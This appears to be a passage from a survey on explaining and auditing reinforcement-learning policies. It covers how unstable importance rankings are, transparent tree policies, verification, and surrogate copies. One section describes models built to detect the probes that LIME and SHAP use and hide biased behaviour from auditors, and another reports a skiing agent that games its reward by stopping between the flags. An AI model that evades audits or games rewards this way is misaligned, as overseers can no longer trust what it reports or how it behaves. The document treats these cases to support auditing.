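Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on altered inputs to find out. For the steering cart, if we want to know whether the command falls when the drift increases from 0.1 to 0.2, we can run the policy once more with the drift at 0.2.

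*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes comparing explanations by how much each could improve a specified decision. Suppose an engineer has to approve or reject a controller that is equally likely to be f or g. Given the score of 0.1, even an ideal decision-maker would be right half the time, the same as without it. Given the gradient, or the command at 0.2, they would always be right. If the engineer instead needed to know whether the current command is above average, the score alone would be enough.

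The question also has to specify whether only the drift reading changes or the cart itself moves. Raising the reading without moving the cart simulates a faulty sensor. Moving the cart also changes the policy's other observations, such as camera images. The policy may respond very differently in the two cases, and running it on an edited reading shows only how it responds to the faulty sensor.

When a question covers many inputs at once, the number of direct queries needed to answer it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This is partly because a region can fill a much smaller share of the neighbourhood as inputs are added. Suppose a policy fails only in a region half as wide as the neighbourhood in every direction. With 10 inputs, that region fills 1/1,024 of the neighbourhood, so it takes about 4,700 random queries to have a 99% chance of hitting it. With the 64 inputs of Yu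 and colleagues' four-legged robot, it fills less than one part in 10¹⁹.

Testing many changes directly takes many runs of the policy, but so does estimating Shapley values, and the resulting scores may still not show what the policy would do if an observation changed. A narrow question takes few runs to answer directly, however many inputs the policy has. Varying one joint angle over 100 values takes 100 runs, and if we know how quickly the policy's output can change with that angle, we can also bound the output between those values.

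### When one changed observation leads to others

A policy's action affects what it observes next, so a complete answer may have to cover many steps. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, search for a set of observations that guarantees the agent's actions over a whole sequence. As long as these observations keep their values, the network must choose the same action as before at each step, whatever the other observations are. A program called a verifier checks each candidate set by searching for a counterexample.

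The obvious approach is to join one copy of the network for each step into a single large network. A sequence of k steps needs a network k times as large, and because verification is NP-complete, the time for each check may grow exponentially with the network's size. Bassan and colleagues avoid the copies by working forwards. They remove as many observations as possible from the first step while holding those at all later steps fixed, then move on to the second step, and so on. Each check involves only one copy of the network.

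The test used agents that navigate a grid, with 8 inputs and up to 14 steps. Finding a set of observations from which nothing more could be removed took about 1 second on average, compared with 304 seconds for the large network. Treating each step separately was just as fast but left 34 observations in the average set instead of 18, because it ignored what earlier observations imply about later ones.

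Finding the smallest possible set is harder. For the large network, only 29.8% of these searches finished within the time limit. A different method, which works backwards from changes that could alter an action, finished 99.7% of them in an average of 39 seconds. This is a large improvement, but 8 inputs is a small number for a policy, and the method also needs an exact description of how the environment moves from one state to the next.

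For larger policies, a practical alternative is to alter the observations and run the whole task. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) does this for robot policies that take in several kinds of input, such as images and instructions. It divides a run into phases and replaces chosen kinds of input during chosen phases. Every run begins from the same state, and the replacements apply to the robot's live observations rather than a recording of the original run, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the run. The resulting scores measure contributions to completing the task, so an input that changes the next movement considerably can still score low if the robot recovers.

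Rerunning is less straightforward when the policy chooses its actions at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) studies agents built on language models, where the observation might be the result of a web search. The method can replace that result, run the agent forward many times, and compare these runs with unchanged runs from the same step. Without the unchanged runs, we might blame the search result for a failure that would often have happened anyway. If the agent succeeds in 50 of 100 unchanged runs and 40 of 100 altered ones, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance.

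## Why do importance rankings change between methods and training runs?

Two engineers can rank the same robot's sensors by importance and get different answers. They may have applied different methods to one policy. They may have applied one method to two policies that perform equally well, perhaps because someone retrained the robot in between. Or the method may rely on random sampling, so its scores vary a little from run to run. Only the variation from sampling goes away with more computation.

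Retraining a model can change importance rankings much more than random sampling in the explanation method does. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained a neural network on 30 measurements of breast tumours and ran KernelSHAP on it 20 times, changing only the random sample of records used to replace hidden inputs. They called a pair of inputs unstable if their importance order flipped more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 11% were unstable, and a larger sample of records reduced this to 4%. When they compared 20 networks trained with different random seeds, 87% were unstable.

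Part of the 87% may come from the test data, because each training run also had its own split into training and test records. In a similar experiment with boosted trees, using the same test records throughout reduced unstable pairs from 162 to 102. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also found that, in models of students on online courses, new random seeds for the model changed the importance scores far more than new seeds for the explanation method.

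LIME's random sampling also makes its scores vary. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this "seed-noise floor" by changing only LIME's random seed. This is a quick first check for a policy too, since differences smaller than the noise aren't worth explaining.

### Different methods on one policy

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people.

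The methods fell into two pairs. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. This makes sense because the first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the input's value or its distance from a baseline.

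On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of each image, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share such choices, including the baseline and the rule for hiding inputs. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input the same way.

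*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also found disagreement when it compared global SHAP and LIME rankings for a credit risk model. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Among those eight, the rank correlation was 0.43. With so few features, that estimate is too uncertain to show that the orders agree at all. The different models in the study agreed with each other much better than the two methods did.

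*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) found similar disagreement about policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing the next customer at each step. For one type of network, the gradient attributed about 60% of the importance to demand and vehicle capacity, while integrated gradients attributed over 40% to delivery time windows, its largest share. A third method, DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input, put more weight on the current state of the route.

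Afifi calls the three methods equally faithful because they did equally well on a deletion test. For each method, altering the highest-scoring customer changed the policy's choice in about half of all steps. But the methods differed on which kind of input mattered, and the test altered customers rather than kinds of input, so it can't show whether capacity or time windows mattered more. Altering every time window, and then every demand, would test this more directly.

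When methods disagree, people often have no good way to choose between them. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no rule at all. Choosing the answer most methods support can also mislead. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that methods that agree "can still be jointly wrong".

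### A cart with two obstacle sensors

Engineers often install two sensors for the same quantity in case one fails. Suppose the warehouse cart has two obstacle sensors that always agree. In an emergency, when the cart has an order to go but an obstacle is near, conditional averaging gives each sensor −0.327 and the order +0.163, the same scores as with the warning lamp. The order scored +0.245 when there was only one sensor.

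Adding a second copy of the obstacle sensor lowers the order's score by a third, although the cart behaves exactly as before. The order gets credit only in sequences where it comes before every obstacle reading, because any obstacle reading already implies that the cart will stop. It comes first in half of the sequences with one sensor and in a third of those with two. Each extra copy would lower its score further.

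Under marginal averaging, the scores depend on how the cart's program uses the two sensors. These four programs act identically as long as both sensors work:

| An obstacle stops the cart if it appears on | First sensor | Second sensor | Order to go | If the first sensor sticks at "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first sensor | −0.735 | 0 | +0.245 | crashes |
| the second sensor | 0 | −0.735 | +0.245 | stops |
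| either sensor | −0.327 | −0.327 | +0.163 | stops |
| both sensors | −0.408 | −0.408 | +0.327 | crashes |

Conditional averaging gives all four programs the same scores: −0.327, −0.327 and +0.163.

As with the lamp, both sets of scores are correct for a cart that reads only the first sensor. The conditional scores reflect which readings predict the stop, while the marginal scores reflect which readings the program uses. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that the two rules can disagree even about an input that only adds a multiple of its value to the output, if that input is correlated with another.

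Marginal scores don't replace a failure test, though. Both sensors get substantial scores whether the cart stops when either one triggers or only when both do, but a single stuck sensor causes a crash only if the cart needs both.

### Policies that act alike but rank inputs differently

Training could produce any of these four programs, since they all earn the same reward. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for this effect in policies. They computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs, then trained 100 neural networks to copy it, changing only the random seed.

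The researchers used COOL-MC to show that 82 of the networks acted identically, meaning they could reach the same states and chose the same action in each. They then ranked each network's ten inputs by gradient. Only 21 of the 82 networks shared their exact ranking with another, which implies 70 different rankings. Most of the variation among those 21 was minor, though. The same four inputs, including the taxi's fuel and its two coordinates, always ranked highest, and only their order changed.

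Gross and colleagues then gave five of the identical policies longer tasks. With seven jobs instead of five, their chances of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94, so the policies differed in ways that had not been visible on the original task. This doesn't show that the rankings could have predicted which policies would fail, because all five had different rankings and the researchers did not test whether policies with the same ranking fail in the same way.

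Afifi also compared routing policies trained with different seeds. The customer with the highest score was the same in only about half of comparisons, but the most important kind of input was the same in 63% to 99%, depending on the type of policy. Rankings of broad groups of inputs may therefore be more reproducible than rankings of individual inputs. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences in behaviour, since the policies also had the same best alternative action only about half the time.

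### Why no ranking can suit every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. They consider three properties that people might want from a ranking:

- *Faithful*: if one input has a higher score than another in a given model, it also ranks higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for all equally good models.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties. This differs from the completeness of an attribution, which means that its scores add up to a difference in output.

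No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two equally good models give some pair of inputs opposite orders. For example, suppose one cart reads only its first obstacle sensor and another reads only its second, and we rank the sensors by the size of their marginal scores. A complete ranking must put one sensor on top, say the first. If the ranking is stable, the first sensor is on top for both carts. But the second sensor has the higher score in the second cart, so the ranking isn't faithful to that cart. If the second sensor were on top instead, the ranking wouldn't be faithful to the first cart.

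Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The proof assumes only that two such models exist, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank above the other in half of all training runs, ignoring exact ties.

Exactly duplicated inputs always tie under conditional averaging, so the theorem's assumption fails for them. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional averaging doesn't prevent ranking changes in general, because inputs that are only partly correlated can still swap ranks if they have equal effects. Their experiment on this point is weak evidence, since they acknowledge that the software option they used doesn't compute conditional scores exactly.

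Two correlated features can keep a stable order if their importance clearly differs. In the tumour data, one such pair had a correlation of 0.82, and its order flipped only 2% of the time across boosted-tree models. The perimeter and area measurements had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces this instability to how boosted trees are trained. Each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. If an early tree happens to use perimeter, it removes much of the error that area could also have explained, so later trees are less likely to use area.

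Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair of inputs had an unstable order. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

The paper's introduction says that the *most important* feature changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey counted a dataset as unstable if any correlated pair of features changed order, even near the bottom of the ranking. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs. But chance can also make a stable pair look unstable, and this is more likely to happen at least once in a dataset with many pairs.

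The survey covers supervised learning, where models learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. The theorem applies equally to policies, but the 68% does not measure how often policies' rankings are unstable. The taxi policies are closer evidence, although they too learned from fixed examples. Agents that learn by trial and error also collect different experience in each training run, which could make their rankings vary more. Researchers still need to test this inference.

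### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues solve this by giving up complete rankings. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, calculates each input's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results. Interchangeable inputs then approach the same score and should count as tied. Because two averages are almost never exactly equal, they also propose treating two inputs as tied unless their average scores differ by at least 1.96 standard errors.

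On artificial data with correlations of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced flips between correlated inputs from 18.7% to 3.7%. Averaging helped much less with tumour perimeter and area, where flips fell from 44.8% to 29.8%. Caraker and colleagues report that flips disappeared with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was only one possible average and nothing to compare it with.

Their own formula suggests that this pair needs many more models. To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5%, the number of models must be about

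M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the true difference in average importance between the two inputs and σ is how much that difference varies between models. For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives roughly 120 models. Training 120 policies would often be too expensive.

Averaging also changes what the scores describe. Suppose half of all training runs produce a cart that reads only the first obstacle sensor, and half produce one that reads only the second. In an emergency, the average marginal score of each sensor is −0.37, but neither kind of cart has these scores. The equal averages correctly show that the task doesn't favour either sensor. But an engineer whose cart reads only the first sensor needs to know that a failure of that sensor would cause a crash, which the averages don't show.

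An average over models is therefore useful for questions about the task or the training method, such as which sensors to include in the next robot. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes research that treats a variable's importance as a range over all models that perform well, which also suits a biologist who wants to know about genes rather than one particular model.

People who investigate an accident or audit a product usually want to know about the one policy in use. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that its ranking doesn't change unless someone retrains the policy or changes the method. Other models' rankings matter to these investigators mainly as a warning that their results may not hold after the next update.

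### Choosing or faking a favourable explanation

When equally good models rank inputs differently, a developer can train many of them and publish the one with the most acceptable explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this "explanation hackability". To measure the risk, the study finds the input that most often appears near the top of the rankings, then calculates the share of models that do not rank it there. The published explanation may be accurate for the published model, so checking that model alone would not reveal how the developer chose it.

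Changing how an input is represented can have a similar effect. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, earlier work found that grouping ages into bands can change SHAP scores even if the trained model stays the same.

A developer can also deliberately build a biased model whose explanations look harmless, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed. LIME and common versions of SHAP test a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The model can detect these inputs and give unbiased outputs for them, while still discriminating against real people.

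The cart's duplicate sensors would make such a trick easy. They never disagree in normal operation, but marginal averaging creates many inputs in which they do. A program could therefore follow one rule when the sensors agree and a safer-looking rule when they disagree. Exact conditional averaging would prevent this particular trick because it uses only situations the cart encounters.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of manipulation, but *TRACE* (2026), a framework for governing commercial AI systems, still lists it as a real risk when companies use explanations to show compliance with rules. An auditor can make manipulation harder by choosing the explanation method and baseline independently and by testing the deployed policy in realistic situations instead of relying on its scores.

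## What can be read from a policy that is transparent by construction?

An engineer who can read the cart's program can find out without importance scores whether one stuck obstacle sensor will cause a crash, because a single line of code shows which sensors the cart relies on.

Of the 54 works in Saulières's survey that learn a readable policy directly, 12 use sets of rules, 10 use decision trees, 4 use equations and 3 use programs. Most of the others split the task between a high-level and a low-level policy, which doesn't by itself make either level readable. Whatever the form of the policy, we can ask which inputs can affect the action, in which direction, and over what range of input values.

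### Linear feedback

Linear feedback is the simplest form. The command is a weighted sum of the readings:

u = −(k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ).

Engineers call each weight k a gain. An input with a gain of zero never affects the command. For any other input, the gain gives how much the command changes per unit of input, and in which direction. This effect is the same at every reading, so an explanation of one command holds for all of them until the motor reaches its limit and the command can't grow any further.

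The gains don't rank the inputs by importance, though. They depend on units, as gradients do, and an input with a large gain may hardly vary in practice.

### Decision trees

The cart's rule is a tree with two questions:

1. Is an obstacle near? If so, stand still.
2. If not, is there an order to go? If so, drive. Otherwise, stand still.

The obstacle sensor decides the action on only 1% of steps, which is why the averages made the order look 25 times as important. In the tree, the obstacle rule has its own branch, which a safety inspector would almost certainly notice. But the tree doesn't show that obstacles are rare, or that the penalty for hitting one is 1,000.

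An input that appears in none of a decision tree's questions can't affect the action. For a single decision, the action stays the same as long as the answers along the path from the top of the tree stay the same, whatever happens to the other inputs. If the questions compare readings with thresholds, the path also gives the exact range over which each reading it tests can vary without changing those answers. The direction of a reading's effect is harder to state, because a tree can test the same reading several times, and raising it may switch an action on and then off again.

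The sequence of questions can also mislead. Suppose the cart's tree tested the order first and the obstacle second. The cart would act the same in every situation. But if an obstacle is near and the order is to wait, the path through the original tree includes only the obstacle, while the path through the new one includes only the order. Both paths are correct, since either fact is enough to keep the cart still. A path therefore gives one sufficient reason for an action, and there may be others. The question at the top also isn't necessarily the most important one.

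### Additive models

An additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up their heights:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

An input's contribution to one action is the height of its curve at the current reading, and the whole curve is its global explanation. The local explanation is therefore a point on the global one and can't conflict with it. If we shift each curve so that it averages zero over the baseline, its height at the current reading is also the input's Shapley value. The two steering rules f and g had the same score at a drift of 0.1, but we can distinguish them by their full curves.

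If the policy uses the total to choose between actions, the curves describe only the total exactly. Suppose the cart drives whenever g − o is greater than ½, where g is 1 if there is an order to go, o is 1 if an obstacle is nearby, and each is otherwise 0. A nearby obstacle always lowers the total by 1, but it changes the action only if there is an order to go.

Many additive models also include pair terms, which depend on two inputs at once. The cart's probability of driving, g(1 − o), needs one. With obstacles near in 2% of steps, and every term centred on its average, it becomes

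g(1 − o) = 0.49 + 0.98(g − 0.5) − 0.5(o − 0.02) − (g − 0.5)(o − 0.02).

The obstacle's own curve has a height of −0.49 whenever an obstacle is near. The Shapley value adds half of the pair term to this:

| Situation | Obstacle's curve | Half of the pair term | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle near, told to go | −0.49 | −0.245 | −0.735 |
| obstacle near, told to wait | −0.49 | +0.245 | −0.245 |

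The same reading now has two local scores, and neither lies on the curve. To explain one action, we also need the pair term's table, or a surface if both readings are continuous. How much of the effect we assign to the curve is partly a matter of convention. The same function can be written as g − g × o, where the obstacle has no curve of its own and the pair term contains its whole effect.

### Short programs

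A program can have a memory. Suppose that whenever the cart detects an obstacle, it stands still for that step and the next two, then follows orders again. The program's text shows exactly which inputs matter and how long an old reading keeps its effect. A score for the current observation could not explain a stop caused by an obstacle detected two steps ago.

Direction and range are harder to read from a program than from a gain or a curve, because stored values and loops can combine over many steps. Some simple facts are also missing from the program's text. For example, if obstacles appear independently in 2% of steps, this program holds the cart back on 5.9% of steps.

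### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use transparent models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. The paper is about predictions in areas such as criminal justice and medicine, but much of the argument carries over to policies.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. Even close agreement doesn't show that the explanation and the model use the same inputs. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that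 COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

This argument is about explanations that imitate a model. Shapley values don't imitate one, and they can be exactly right about what they measure. But the two steering rules showed that even an exact score may not reveal what the policy would do next, so Rudin's practical worry also applies to Shapley values.

Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog. One explains the label "Siberian husky" and the other explains the label "transverse flute", but the maps look almost the same.

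Complexity causes practical errors as well. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge who doesn't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime also can't correct for that omission.

Rudin rejects the usual defence of opaque models, that interpretable ones are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. Rudin also presents a three-rule model, based on age, sex and previous offences, with error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from a Florida county. The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks,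 since experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque mainly because it is a trade secret.

Rudin suggests a possible law that would ban deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well transparent methods perform.

### Size, meaning and performance

Transparent models can become too large to read. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, and VIPER, a well-known method for turning neural policies into trees, produces trees with 1,000 nodes. A balanced tree of that size reaches any action after about nine tests, so a person can follow a single decision (local transparency) but can't take in the whole policy (global transparency).

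Making the tree smaller can remove a question the policy needs. Rudin describes a training objective that adds a penalty for each branch to the share of wrong answers. If we fitted a tree to the cart's recorded actions with a penalty of 2% per branch, the obstacle question would disappear, because it corrects only 1% of actions. The smaller tree would look clear and accurate, but the cart would crash. *SPOT* (2025) argues more generally that fitting a fixed set of examples is not enough, and that a tree policy has to be evaluated on how the environment responds to it. If we measured reward instead, the obstacle question would stay, because it is worth 10 per step.

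People can understand a policy's rules only if they also understand its inputs. A decision tree that splits on whether pixel 3,012 is brighter than 0.4 is transparent only in a formal sense. Rudin therefore limits the claim about accuracy to meaningful features, and concedes that building such features takes time and expertise.

Simple forms can also perform worse, although this varies a lot by task. In *ReShap* (2026), decision trees that copied one neural Ms. Pac-Man agent kept 98.9% of its return, while linear regression kept almost none. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, copied neural policies for four gaits of a simulated four-legged robot. Additive models with optional pair terms performed slightly better than the original networks at trotting, pacing and bounding, but short formulas could control the robot on their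 own for only a couple of strides. Even when a copy fails, a better search might find a good policy of the same form.

### Policies trained in readable form

Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning is difficult because its yes-or-no questions have no useful gradient. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a method called SYMPOL. The tree makes hard decisions when it chooses an action, but the gradient computation ignores the rounding that makes them hard. A neural network estimates the return during training, but the finished policy doesn't need the network.

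The tree is therefore deployed as trained, without a later conversion that could reduce its performance. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average and performed comparably to neural networks in most test environments, and better in those with categorical observations. Fifty nodes are a lot to keep in mind at once, but a person can check them one by one.

Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, take a more gradual route. Their policy decides when to maintain a steel bridge, based on the share of each part that is in each of four conditions. Each question compares a weighted sum of these shares with a threshold, and early in training the answer is a probability:

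σ((w·x + b)/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

As training lowers the temperature T, the probability of each answer moves closer to 0 or 1. If w·x + b is 0.1, the probability is 0.52 at T = 1 and 0.99995 at T = 0.01. At that point, replacing the probabilities with hard answers changes little. A penalty on the weights shrinks the unneeded ones, and a pruning step then removes questions that no longer matter or that no bridge could reach. The result is an ordinary tree with hard answers, which Moayyedi and Yang describe as small enough for people to understand and audit.

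Bridge engineers should find the tree easy to read because its weighted sums resemble the health indices they already use. The four shares always add up to 100%, so one can't rise unless another falls. To find the effect of a worsening part, we therefore have to compare the weights of the two conditions involved, since the sign of a single weight isn't enough.

For games played from images, a readable policy first needs readable concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that choose actions in three stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second computes relations such as distances and speeds, using functions that a person has supplied. The third is a decision tree over these concepts, which the researchers extracted with VIPER from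 a small trained network. A person can also guide the agent by removing concepts or adding rewards. The table compares average scores with those of a neural network that learned from pixels:

| Game | Tree | Tree with guidance | Network on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
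| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The trees perform well, but the comparison favours them. They received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, while the network had to learn to detect objects from images. The networks also scored far below their best. In an older version of the games, the same training method scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The guided trees also had extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing, which a neural agent could have used too.

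The trees also depended heavily on the supplied relations. Without them, the trees performed worse in six of the nine games. Neural agents that observed the same objects performed worse in one, because a network can compute distances itself. Someone therefore has to know in advance which concepts matter to the trees.

An agent with a readable policy can still do badly when its task changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. SCoBots' performance fell the least, by about 20% overall. But like the other agents that observe objects, they did much worse in most games where the researchers changed the gameplay rather than the colours. People improved in most of the altered games.

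### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues examined the path through one SCoBots tree for Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Surprisingly, the agent chose its move by comparing its own paddle's height with its opponent's, and largely ignored the height of the ball.

This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

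Saliency maps for neural agents trained on the same game had highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect of a sensible player, so nothing looked wrong. Highlighting the opponent's paddle wasn't exactly false, but it couldn't show that the agent was using the paddle as a substitute for the ball.

To test the idea, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the neural agents and the trees fell to the level of random play. This test alone leaves some doubt about the neural agents, because they had never seen a screen with only one paddle and might have failed for that reason.

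A second version of the game removes this doubt by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is going. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, report that a neural agent's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained on this version reached 18.1, so it isn't harder to learn. A few human players scored about the same in both versions, −13.7 and −12.2, though both scores are low.

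Blüml and colleagues repeated the test with six kinds of neural agent. Five collapsed, including DQN, whose score fell from 19 to −15. The sixth, IMPALA, which has a different network architecture, only fell from 9 to 6, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training a new agent, which could play both the ordinary game and the one with the invisible opponent. Reading the tree gave them the hypothesis and showed them where to intervene, but they still needed the altered games to confirm that the neural agents had the same weakness.

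### Equally good rules and their consequences

The two Pong trees score almost the same in the ordinary game, 17.2 and 17.5, although one relies on the opponent's paddle and the other doesn't receive it as an input. Training can still produce a transparent policy that relies on either of two correlated inputs. Transparency only lets a reader see which one, and the reader has to know enough about the game to realise that relying on that input is a problem. Delfosse and colleagues understood their tree only after they had studied how the opponent moves.

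Being able to read a rule also isn't enough to know what will happen when the policy runs. Suppose the cart that drives along a lane uses the linear rule u = −5z, where z is its drift to the right. Every command steers back towards the middle, but the cart moves sideways by half of each command, so it overshoots and ends up further out than before. A drift of 0.1 becomes −0.15, then 0.225. After five steps the cart is 0.76 from the middle, the same distance as under rule f, which steers the wrong way.

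We can read the gain of 5 from the policy, but we need to know how the cart moves to tell that it's too high. With a gain of k, each step multiplies the drift by 1 − k/2, so the cart settles in the middle only if k is between 0 and 4.

Readable rewards can surprise their designers in the same way. Delfosse and colleagues gave a skiing agent an extra reward based on its distance from the two flags of the next gate, to encourage it to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there.

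### Checking a readable policy by proof

Formal verification can answer questions about consequences by combining the policy with a model of the environment and proving a property for every possible situation. Suppose the cart steers by a tree with three branches:

- If the drift is above 0.1, move left by 0.2.
- If the drift is below −0.1, move right by 0.2.
- Otherwise, go straight.

With one short calculation for each of the policy's three branches, we can prove that a cart starting anywhere between −1 and 1 never leaves that range and ends up within 0.1 of the middle. In the first branch, a drift between 0.1 and 1 becomes a drift between −0.1 and 0.8. The second branch is the mirror image, and in the third the drift doesn't change. The cart therefore stays in range, and since each correction removes 0.2, it needs at most five steps to reach the middle.

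If the cart moved by 0.5 instead of 0.2, the tree would be just as readable, but the proof would fail. A drift of 0.2 would become −0.3, then 0.2 again, so the cart would swing from side to side forever. A verifier could return this loop as a counterexample.

Trees suit this kind of proof because the action is constant within each branch. A neural network can have far more regions to check. Marton and colleagues note that methods such as VIPER accept large trees because they are designed more for verification than for reading, so a tree too big for a person to read may still be small enough for a verifier to check. A policy can be verified without being readable, as the model checking of the neural sepsis policy showed, but that method had to enumerate every state.

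Any such proof is only as reliable as its model of the environment. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) argues that interpretable policies are needed to certify controllers for high-speed airflow, but warns that agents can learn to exploit numerical errors in a simulator. A proof based on the same simulator would inherit those errors. Similarly, in a model of Pong where the opponent always follows the ball, a verifier might prove that an agent that copies the opponent's paddle movements returns every shot. The agent would still lose to an opponent that stands still, even though the proof is valid for the model.

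## Does a transparent copy explain the network it was copied from?

Small trees are easier to read and verify than neural networks, but engineers often start with a network that already works. They can train a surrogate policy to imitate the network and read the surrogate instead. What they learn about the surrogate may not be true of the network, even if the two almost always choose the same action.

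Suppose a neural network drives the warehouse cart, and we copy it with a decision tree that has a single split and always outputs the ordered action. The tree matches the network in 99% of steps, but anyone who took it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that obstacles don't affect the network's actions.

### Imitation and drift

The simplest way to make a copy is to run the original policy, record its observations and actions, and fit a model that predicts the actions. The copy's fidelity is the share of steps on which it chooses the same action as the original. For continuous actions, researchers usually measure the average squared error instead.

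A copy can match the recording well and still fail once it takes control. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that this happens because the recording contains only situations that the original's own good actions lead to. A small error puts the copy in a slightly different situation, where it has fewer examples to go by, so it makes further errors. If the copy errs with probability ε in the original's situations, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, instead of Tε. With a 1% error rate over 20 steps, that is up to 4 mistakes instead of 0.2.

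In one experiment, a copy learned to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck right in front of obstacles, because the program's games contained no examples of what to do there. Recording more of the program's games did not help.

Their remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the original policy and train a first copy on its actions.
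2. Run the copy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Find out what the original would do in each of them, and add these answers to the data.
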